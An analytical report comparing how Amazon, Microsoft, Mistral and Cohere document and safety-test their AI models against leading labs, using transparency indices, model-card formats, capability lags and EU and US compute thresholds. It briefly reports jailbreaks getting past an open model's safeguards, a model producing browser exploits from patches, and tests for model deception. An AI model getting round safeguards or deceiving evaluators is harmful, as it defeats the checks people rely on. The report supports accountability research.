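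The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google. For six others, including Mistral and Anthropic, the team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately. The companies could then dispute the results or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average score was about 41. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI scored between 26 and 46, with Amazon below Anthropic and above OpenAI. Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

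Part of that fall comes from changes to the test, since the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. But the other companies faced the same changes, and Amazon lost only two points, Google six and OpenAI 14. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, though Anthropic stopped too and lost only five points. The choice of model probably hurt Mistral as well. The team scored Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not released, so Mistral got no credit for the open weights of its other models.

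On Stanford CRFM's 2025 transparency index, Mistral earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. OpenAI and Anthropic earned at most three each, so these two leading labs disclose almost as little about training as Mistral does. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, reports that Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

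Microsoft and Cohere declined to take part. Microsoft had been in the 2024 edition, and Cohere in the 2023 edition, where it scored close to the average of 37. Wan and colleagues list some of the reasons companies gave for declining, but don't name the companies. One said it was too busy. Another argued that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. That argument is weak, because the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

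### How one launch post passes and fails

The index's report on Mistral Medium 3 shows how narrow each indicator is. Mistral's launch post gives 14 benchmark scores, including 92.1% on HumanEval, a programming test. It also gives results from people choosing between Medium 3's answers and those of rival models.

Stanford CRFM gave Mistral a point on one indicator for testing its model's abilities before release and publishing the results at release. Mistral got no point on the next indicator, which covers publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce those results, because it wrote only that it had used the same "internal evaluation pipeline" for all the benchmarks.

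A customer can compare the 92.1% with a rival's score but can't check whether Mistral's prompts or settings helped its own model. Neither indicator requires tests for danger, so Mistral could have earned both points with programming and mathematics tests alone.

### Open weights and training data

Two European projects check narrower kinds of openness. One, the European Open Source AI Index, records which parts of a model the public can get. According to the index, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 from both before and after the final training stages, under a standard open-source license. The index lists no training data information, training code or research paper for the model. It describes the model card as mostly about how to run the model, but its link to the card leads to another company's model, apparently by mistake.

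The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers Mistral's Large 3. Its table of dangerous-capability tests lists the model as "Not Mentioned" for both biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. This doesn't contradict the European index, because the two measure different things. Mistral's entry in the European index would hardly change if the company published a dangerous-capability test.

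The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades companies' public summaries of training data on criteria such as completeness and clarity to an ordinary reader. AIAL found no summary for Amazon's Nova 2, so every field in its assessment reads "N/A". The page is undated, and Amazon may have published a summary since.

However, Amazon had answered Stanford's questions about how it acquired training data for its earlier flagship, Nova Premier. Stanford can therefore give Amazon some credit for openness about data, while AIAL has nothing to grade. This is partly because Stanford accepted answers to a questionnaire and AIAL was looking for a particular public document.

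### Promises and safety tests

Other scorers concentrate on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, checked whether 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the US government from 2023 onward. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators based on eight commitments and accepted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The study appeared in the 2025 proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI ethics.

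OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and the average was 54%. Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google each scored at least 60%. Cohere was outside the top six and scored zero for protecting model weights from theft, as did ten other companies. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of such protection, so a company that keeps its good security private would also score zero. Mistral never signed these commitments.

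Only seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting on a model's abilities, limits, uses, risks and tests. Companies could also earn points for watermarking, rewards for people who report security flaws, education programs and research on problems such as climate change. Amazon and Microsoft are large enough to do all of this, so a score of 60% is a poor measure of the quality of their model documentation.

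SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scores only safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for firm commitments than for phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Amazon and Microsoft 18% each. Cohere came last with 8%.

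These scores are all low, but the standard is deliberately high. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 51%. The scores also predate the changes Anthropic made to its framework in February 2026, and probably those Microsoft made that month. SaferAI has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave more weight to what companies had done. In July 2025 it scored Anthropic at 27%, Google DeepMind at 21%, OpenAI at 17% and Microsoft at 3%. Microsoft scored 1% in the largest category, risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities. These scores predate MAI-1-preview, which Microsoft announced in August 2025.

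The Future of Life Institute published the most recent broad ranking in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Mistral came last with 0.33 out of 4.3, while Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Mistral failed five of the six categories and got a D- in the other, information sharing. It did not answer the institute's survey.

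This grade covers safety as a whole, not just disclosure. The panel also considered how models did on outside safety tests, how companies treat whistleblowers and whether they have a plan for controlling much more powerful AI. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but says little about them.

### Why the rankings conflict

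The table lists the numerical results. Percentages can't be compared across rows, because 18% is the median in SaferAI's study but would be a very poor result in the White House study.

| Scoring | Amazon | Microsoft | Mistral | Cohere | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | At least 60% | At least 60% | Not a signatory | Outside the top six | 83.3% | At least 60% | At least 60% |
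| Safety practices (AI Lab Watch) | Not covered | 3% | Not covered | Not covered | 17% | 27% | 21% |
| Transparency, out of 100 (Wan and colleagues) | 26 to 46, above OpenAI | Declined | 18 | Declined | 26 to 46 | 26 to 46 | 26 to 46 |
| Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | 18% | 18% | No framework to score | 8% | 33% | 34% | 20% |
| Overall safety, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) | Not covered | Not covered | 0.33 | Not covered | 2.28 | 2.66 | 2.01 |

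Amazon scores higher than OpenAI on transparency, even though OpenAI publishes much more about safety tests, mostly because of the indicators Stanford chose. A third of them cover data, computing power and other inputs, about which OpenAI discloses almost nothing. Of the 30 indicators on the model itself, only 11 cover risks, safeguards and danger thresholds. Each indicator is worth one point, so OpenAI gains nothing from disclosing far more than the minimum needed to earn it. OpenAI would score well above Amazon on the eight questions used in this report, which are mainly about safety.

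Microsoft's position varies even more between scorers. It was only two points behind Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but 18 points behind on AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues found that Google's framework relied heavily on discretionary wording, and they gave Microsoft's framework more than twice as many points for governance. But Google had published test results for its models, which count toward a score on AI Lab Watch but not in a study of frameworks. Microsoft later released MAI-Thinking-1 without publishing any dangerous-capability tests of the model, even though the company had a detailed framework.

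SaferAI used to score model documentation too, but stopped because companies publish such different amounts that larger ones could have an unfair advantage. Its ratings now compare companies' promises more consistently, but they don't show whether a company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share its test results.

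Mistral had the most consistent results, scoring badly on both transparency and safety. Even the index that gives it credit for open weights gives it credit for almost nothing else. The two rankings aren't fully independent, since Mistral lost points in both for disclosing little, but they come from different teams that assessed different models a year apart.

### Missing companies

Microsoft and Amazon each appear in three of the five rankings in the table, and Mistral and Cohere each appear in two. The absences have different causes, and few of them reflect the quality of a company's documents.

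The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, but it also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was probably included to represent Europe. It ranked last of the nine companies scored. Cohere was not one of them, so it is unknown whether it would have done better or worse than Mistral.

Cohere came last in SaferAI's study, with 8%, but it was scored only because it had published a framework, as it promised in Seoul. Mistral made the same promise but did not publish a framework, so it received no score, which is arguably worse than coming last.

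Amazon may have lost credit because the Future of Life Institute left it out of its assessment. The institute reported that none of the nine companies it covered had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. By then, Amazon had published a paragraph about its study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 people. If Amazon had been included, the panel could have considered that study, though it might well have criticized how little Amazon disclosed about it.

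## Where did each company's document format come from?

Two companies' documents can look alike because one company copied the other, or because both used the same tests, took advice from the same people or filled in the same government form. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere had at least six formats to draw on, including the leading labs' system card.

| Format | First appeared | Main fields |
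|---|---|---|
| Research model card | Draft in 2018, published in 2019 | Model details, intended use, results for different groups of people, test and training data, ethical considerations |
| Hugging Face card | Current template from 2022 | Uses and out-of-scope uses, bias, risks and limitations, training, test results, sample code, contact |
| AWS service card | 2022 | Basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design, deployment advice |
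| System card | 2022 | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the model's own conduct, outside testing |
| EU Model Documentation Form | July 2025 | Provider, release dates, architecture, license, uses, training process, data, compute, energy |
| Microsoft Foundry catalogue page | 2025 or earlier | Capabilities, uses, technical details, training, distribution, safety evaluations, limitations |

Margaret Mitchell, who led the work on the research model card, later joined Hugging Face and helped write its model card template. AWS designed its service cards for narrow products such as face matching, and introduced them a few months before OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4.

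The EU form is part of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It marks each item for one or more of three audiences: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and businesses that build the model into their own products. Businesses should receive their items without asking, while authorities have to request theirs. The Code only encourages companies to consider making the information public. The form has no field for safety test results.

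If two companies' documents share a field that a law requires, that is weak evidence of copying. Shared odd wording or a shared section that nobody required is much stronger evidence. Dates can also rule out some explanations, because a company can't have copied a document written after its own.

### Amazon's "system-card-style" evaluation

Amazon uses the term "model card" for a page that has little in common with the research format. AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* lists the model's launch date, input and output types, and its availability in 26 cloud regions. It refers readers to the service card for information about development. The July 2025 evaluation of Nova Premier is a better document to compare with a system card.

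Krishna and colleagues called their paper a "system-card-style disclosure". They also cited OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 when they compared Premier's weapons-related scores with those of other models. So they knew the leading labs' documents and wanted readers to see theirs as the same kind of document. They hoped their paper would become a "transparent template" for other companies' safety audits.

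The source of the contents is harder to trace. The table shows which risks each company's safety framework covered in December 2025 and how many of nine common elements it contained, according to METR. These elements include capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment.

| Company | Risks covered | Common elements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI research | 9 |
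| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; AI research; manipulation; misalignment | 9 |
| Microsoft | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; autonomy, including AI research | 9 |
| Amazon | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; AI research | 8 |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discrimination; insecure code | 4 |

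Amazon's framework lists the same risks as Anthropic's policy, which came first. METR (2025) derived the nine elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before checking other companies' frameworks, which partly explains the three leaders' perfect scores. METR published its first analysis in August 2024, six months before Amazon's framework came out, so Amazon could have used METR's list without reading any of the three policies.

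Amazon thanked METR for feedback on the framework. METR also designed the main test of AI research and reviewed the results. METR's involvement could have made Amazon's work resemble that of other developers METR had advised or tested, even if nobody at Amazon was copying them.

Another shared influence is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon joined in 2024. Amazon's framework cites the Forum's classification of safety tests for its definition of an uplift study and for the term "safeguards evaluation". The Forum noted in a later report that every member had a framework. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a "current consensus" on thresholds for biological risk. That paper came out about three months after Amazon's framework, so it can't have been a source, but it suggests that the companies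 were settling on common definitions.

The benchmarks also have common sources. Amazon took ProtocolQA from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tests that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet five months earlier. Researchers at more than twenty academic institutions and companies developed WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge. Cybench and RE-Bench, which cover hacking and AI research, were also public by the end of 2024. A team looking for good tests in early 2025 would probably have found most of these without reading a rival's system card.

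The closest precedent for Amazon's paper may be a different Anthropic document, a separate report from May 2024 on how Claude 3 Opus measured against Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Amazon's paper serves the same purpose for Nova Premier, but it doesn't cite the Anthropic report, and any company with a safety framework might decide to report on it separately.

Amazon probably borrowed the idea of a system card, since it said it did. The evidence that it also copied the risks and tests is much weaker. Early drafts of Amazon's framework and METR's comments on them would show whether Amazon had chosen its three risks before it asked for advice.

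### Microsoft's card and the EU form

Some fields in Microsoft AI's July 2026 card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its model for finding security flaws, look more like government paperwork than a safety report. The table compares the card with the EU form. The middle column shows whether the form marks an item for businesses that use the model or only for authorities.

| Item in the EU form | For businesses? | In Microsoft's card? |
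|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal name | Yes | Yes, as "Developer" |
| EU release date | Yes | Yes |
| Model dependencies | Yes | Yes, under the same heading |
| Architecture, inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution channels | Yes | Yes, under the same heading |
| License and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Additional assets, such as code or data | Yes | The field is there, but Microsoft "has not supplied this information" |
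| Intended uses and means of integration | Yes | Yes |
| Required hardware and software | Yes | Only that the model is for use within MDASH, Microsoft's security system |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | In a linked data summary |
| Total number of parameters | No | Yes, 137 billion |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | No | No |
| Reasons for key training choices | No | No |
| Training time and compute | No | No |
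| Energy used in training | No | No |

Microsoft very probably took these fields from the EU form. It published nearly everything that the form marks for businesses and almost nothing that the form reserves for authorities. The main exception is the number of parameters, which Microsoft published although the form doesn't require companies to share it with businesses. A team imitating a system card would have had no reason to divide the information this way.

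The entry for an authorised EU representative comes not from that form but from a second EU document, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers based outside the EU have to appoint a representative inside it. Microsoft named the same Irish subsidiary as both developer and representative, although a developer in Ireland wouldn't need one, so it looks as if someone was filling in a form line by line.

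Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) closely follows the European Commission's template, down to the numbering of its main sections. The summary's date is stronger evidence that EU law was the cause. Microsoft released the model on 2 June but didn't put it on the EU market until 12 August, and version 1.0 of the summary has the August date. Microsoft doesn't always wait for the EU launch, however, since its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) is dated the day that model came out, when the EU launch was still "coming soon".

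Much of the rest of the card resembles the pages in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, where customers choose among models from many developers. Both have headings for out-of-scope uses, responsible AI considerations, known limitations and benchmarking methodology. Some catalogue headings also resemble items in the EU form, including distribution channels and "training, testing and validation". Microsoft may have added the EU items to its catalogue, then reused the layout for its own models. Archived catalogue pages from before July 2025 would help show whether it did.

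The sentence "The provider has not supplied this information", which fills six fields of the MAI-Thinking-1 card, also comes from the catalogue. It is Microsoft's default text for an empty field. Aspire's *OpenAI Fields*, documentation for a Microsoft programming tool, reproduces catalogue entries for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 that have the same sentence in many fields. The gaps in the MAI-Thinking-1 card are therefore more likely to result from neglect than from a deliberate refusal to disclose, though Microsoft could easily have filled them in.

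The account of red teaming is the part of the MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card most like a system card. It could have come from Microsoft's own documents, since its catalogue already had a heading for safety evaluations and the card's phrase "leading indicators" comes from its safety framework. Microsoft may also have learned from OpenAI's cards, because it sells OpenAI's models. A section on deception or awareness of being tested would have been better evidence of imitation, because neither the catalogue nor the EU form has a place for one.

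### Mistral's and Cohere's cards

Mistral and Cohere both publish model cards on Hugging Face. Cohere Labs' March 2025 card for Command A keeps several headings from Hugging Face's template, including "Model Details" and the distinctive "Model Card Contact", so Cohere started with that template. It left out the template's sections on out-of-scope uses and on bias, risks and limitations, along with the information that belongs in them.

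Cohere's card also contains the clearest evidence of direct copying in the four companies' documents, but the source was Meta. Cohere describes Command A as "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture" and writes, "Models input text only." Both phrases appear in Meta's July 2023 card for Llama 2. The plural made sense for Llama 2, a family of models of different sizes, but Command A is a single model. The wording is harmless technical boilerplate, and it suggests Cohere was looking at another open-weight developer's card when it wrote its own.

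Mistral's card for Large 3 contains information that is common on Hugging Face, so its format can't be traced to a particular source. Neither Mistral's card nor Cohere's has the EU fields found in Microsoft's. One likely reason is that the Code exempts models with free and open-source licenses from the documentation form unless they pose systemic risk. Large 3 and Cohere's newer Command A+ both have such licenses. Command A doesn't, but its card came out four months before the form.

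Even a company that completes the form doesn't have to publish it, so a public card without EU fields reveals little about what the company has given to regulators or customers. If Mistral has completed the form for Large 3, the most likely place to find it is the zip file of documentation on its governance site.

Microsoft's catalogue pages are also a poor guide to what Mistral and Cohere have disclosed, because an empty field may only mean that nobody copied the information across. Microsoft's *Mistral Large 24.11* has the default sentence in 17 fields, including safety evaluations and known limitations. Microsoft's *Cohere Command R* also has it in 17, including the field for out-of-scope uses, even though Cohere had described unintended uses in its own 2024 card.

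Microsoft has since adopted a shorter layout. Its *Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026* page lists "Quick facts", such as the publisher and types of input, but apparently has no fields for safety evaluations or limitations, so customers can no longer see that this information is missing.

The training-data summaries from Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere resemble one another because the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes their sections, even for open-source models.

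Like Cohere, Microsoft didn't name the websites that supplied the most data. The Commission asks for the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or the top 5% or top 1,000 for small and medium-sized companies. Microsoft instead referred to "reference and knowledge sites", blogging platforms and news outlets. The two companies' summaries are dated four days apart, in late July 2026.

Cohere could have copied the approach from a summary that Microsoft (2025) had published by December 2025. But the Commission asks for an answer in "summarised narrative form", which companies can read as permission to leave out names. Both companies also had the same reason to be vague, because a list of websites could help copyright owners make claims against them.

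## Does a less capable model justify a shorter safety report?

A second-tier developer could defend a short safety report by arguing that its model is too weak to need a longer one. Microsoft made a similar argument in 2024, when it said that releasing Phi-3 would add little to the risk from models already available. If weaker models do need less safety reporting, that excuses many of the gaps in the four companies' documents.

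### The case for writing less

The argument for a shorter report is that someone who wants help with a cyberattack can already choose from dozens of models, so a new one helps only if it is more capable, cheaper or easier to misuse than the rest. If it is none of these, the public would learn very little from a long report on its dangers.

Official testing partly supports this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It found that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. Many other open-weight models are weaker than GLM-5.2.

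Testing is also expensive. Amazon's uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite involved nearly 800 people, and few companies of Cohere's size could run a study that large for every release. Requiring a 300-page system card from every developer would favor the richest ones.

The leading labs write shorter reports for weaker models too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from October 2025, was much shorter than the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published two weeks earlier. Anthropic still tested whether Haiku could help with weapons, concluded that the risk was limited, and released it under a lower safety standard than Sonnet's.

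Safety duties can grow with a model's capability without disappearing for the least capable models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates this by showing how a developer might comply with the EU's Code of Practice and California's law, though METR says the draft isn't its recommendation. The hypothetical developer runs quick, mostly automated tests each time a model's effective compute doubles, and a full assessment before release. It has to protect a model's weights from theft only if the model is at least as capable as one that anyone can download.

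### How far behind are these models?

The best recent estimate of how far one of the four companies trails the leading labs comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka took each model's score on an index of general ability and looked for the first public closed model that had matched it. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on 3 December, 177 days after Claude Fable 5 had reached that level. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

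Other estimates cover the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch's index of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A fourth analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

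| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 177 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, general ability | 93 days |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models from January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Lee and Barry | Best open-weight model in October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Leading open-weight models in mid-2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
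| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that some open-weight models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, which would make the true lag longer than most indexes imply. All the estimates also compare only public models, and as Raschka points out, the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

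Even so, the lag is short enough that the leading labs were recently writing long reports on models at the same level. Ergo matches Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5's system card ran to 319 pages in June 2026. The index measures general ability, so Ergo may be much weaker than Fable 5 on pathogens or hacking. But if Fable 5 needed that much testing in June, it is hard to see why an open-weight model with the same score would need none in December.

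### What a trailing model can still do

A model's general score is a poor predictor of specific dangers. Nova Premier was never among the world's best models, yet it outscored expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problems. Microsoft's MAI Cyber 2 Flash roughly matches GPT-6 Astra on one test of finding security flaws. A developer's model can trail the leading models overall but match them in a dangerous field, and the developer can find this out only by testing.

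The danger a model poses also depends on what it can do, however it ranks against other models. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, even though it was six or seven months behind the best closed models at the time.

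Thresholds in safety frameworks are mostly absolute for the same reason. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build sophisticated attacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities about five months later, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, so they had an interest in this result. However, Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

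GLM-5.3 also supports the case for a shorter report. If attackers can already download a strong hacking model with weak safeguards, another open-weight model adds less risk. Amazon could reasonably argue this about Ergo, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher on Raschka's index and had been available for download for almost four weeks when Ergo came out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received, so people whose requests Ergo refuses have other options.

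I think that is the open-weight developers' best argument, but it needs evidence for each kind of danger. Ergo might be worse than Kimi at hacking but better at biology. Amazon could check by running both models through the same tests. Without this check, each developer can use another developer's untested model as an excuse, and the least careful company sets the standard.

Open weights make a mistake harder to correct, because the developer can't recall a download. Users can also improve a downloaded model by training it further and connecting it to better tools. The last three weeks of training made Mistral's Large 4 much better at coding tasks, and a well-funded user could attempt something similar. This worry fades somewhat with time, since most attackers will move on to newer models.

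Cost also justifies fewer omissions than it seems to. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are cheap to run, and publishing existing results costs almost nothing. For example, Microsoft could have added the jailbreak success rate to its card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and Amazon could have given the size of the radiological uplift.

A fair short report for a weaker model might be five pages long. It would give scores on a few tests of the model's ability to help with weapons, hacking and AI research, run on a version trained not to refuse. It would compare those scores with those of a model that people can already download, and state whether the new model crosses any of the company's thresholds. Low scores would then be the company's evidence that a short report is enough.

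### Two models of similar ability

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is a more direct test of the low-capability argument. Microsoft AI describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 "across a wide-range of benchmarks", and people who compared the two models' answers slightly preferred Microsoft's. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, less than four months before MAI-Thinking-1. If capability decided how much a developer publishes, the two models should have similar documents.

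Microsoft and Anthropic both published their main document at release. Microsoft disclosed more about training, including the number of tokens and chips, while Anthropic gave only its usual general description of the data. Both companies tested how well their models refuse harmful requests. In Microsoft's tests, the most persistent type of jailbreak succeeded about equally often against the two models.

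The reports differ on dangerous capabilities, capability thresholds and the model's own behavior. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 for help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It released the model under ASL-3 safeguards, which it uses when it can't rule out that a model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. It also tested for deception and other misaligned behavior, and for resistance to prompt injection. Microsoft called structured dangerous-capability tests "out of scope for this release", didn't say whether its model had reached a capability threshold, and reported nothing on deception or prompt injection.

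So low capability can't explain the gap, at least by Microsoft's own account of how good its model is. Microsoft might answer that the benchmarks mainly cover mathematics, science and programming, and that MAI-Thinking-1 could still know much less than Sonnet 4.6 about pathogens. That is possible, but finding out would require testing the model's knowledge of pathogens.

Microsoft could have given a stronger reply in its report, that releasing MAI-Thinking-1 probably added little risk. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, matched Sonnet 4.6 on a general index after only 2.2 months. By June, anyone could download a model of roughly that ability, while Microsoft offered MAI-Thinking-1 only to customers it had approved. A few scores for both models would have supported the argument.

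Experience is a more likely explanation. Anthropic had been running these tests for years and could repeat them on a new model with modest effort, whereas MAI-Thinking-1 was the first model from Microsoft AI's new development process. But Amazon was also fairly new to this work, and it published a full evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, a cheaper and less ambitious model.

### Which laws apply?

Lawmakers have also tried to tie developers' duties to how capable their models are. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, they mostly use training compute instead, often combined with the developer's revenue.

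| Law | Who has the main duties | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model |
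| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

#### Europe

The EU has two levels of rules, based on how many operations were used to train a model. Developers of models above 10^23 operations have to meet rules on documentation and copyright, and the safety rules begin at the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, according to CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University.

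The Code of Practice sets out one way to follow those rules. A developer must always assess four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, so that it can't relax the limits when a launch is near. It must also write a report on each model that justifies its conclusion about the risks. The European Commission lists Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere as signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

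In principle, this is close to a system card, but the public may never see even a summary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's limited duty to publish summaries doesn't apply to a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This exemption puts the low-capability argument in legal form. It excuses a trailing developer from publishing, but only after enough testing to show that its model qualifies.

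The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, which gives Amazon and Cohere extra time for Nova Premier and Command A.

#### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure from fewer developers. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These items overlap with several of the eight questions.

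In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written specifically for SB 53. Of the four companies, Microsoft has done the most to adapt to the law, since its February 2026 revision extends its framework to any model the law covers. Amazon's and Cohere's frameworks date from February 2025, before SB 53, and Mistral has not published one.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which is a very small sum for Amazon or Microsoft. Illinois may have more influence on what companies disclose. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

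### Do the four companies' models reach the thresholds?

None of the four companies has published total training compute, but the rule of thumb used earlier for Phi-4 gives estimates for some models. The rule is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the parameter.

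For MAI-Thinking-1, the calculation is 6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion, or about 7 × 10^24. If a developer hasn't disclosed the number of tokens, the same formula gives how many would take the model past 10^25.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 8 × 10^23 |
| Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1 | 34.7 billion | 33.55 trillion | 7 × 10^24 before reinforcement learning |
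| Cohere Command A+ | 25 billion | Not found | Passes 10^25 at 67 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | Not found | Passes 10^25 at 41 trillion tokens |
| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | Not found | Passes 10^25 at 30 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not used here | Not found | About 10^25, from the number of chips and training time |

Ergo may well be above the EU's higher threshold. If Amazon trained it on as many tokens as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1, the training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

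MAI-Thinking-1 is closer to the threshold than it appears in the table, because the EU also counts later stages of training. Reinforcement learning would have to add about 3 × 10^24 operations to reach the threshold. The 4,864 chips that Microsoft used at the peak of that stage would need about four weeks to do this if they ran at a tenth of their top speed, which is a guess. Microsoft put the model on the EU market in August, so it should know the exact total, and publishing it would settle whether the safety rules apply.

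The American threshold, 10^26, is much higher. Ergo would need about 300 trillion tokens to reach it, roughly nine times as many as MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on. SB 53 probably doesn't cover any of the models in the table. Microsoft's November models could be larger, and Amazon has disclosed too little about Nova for an estimate.

### Compute is a weak measure of capability

It is now much harder for a developer to cite training compute below 10^26 operations as proof that its model is well behind the frontier. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

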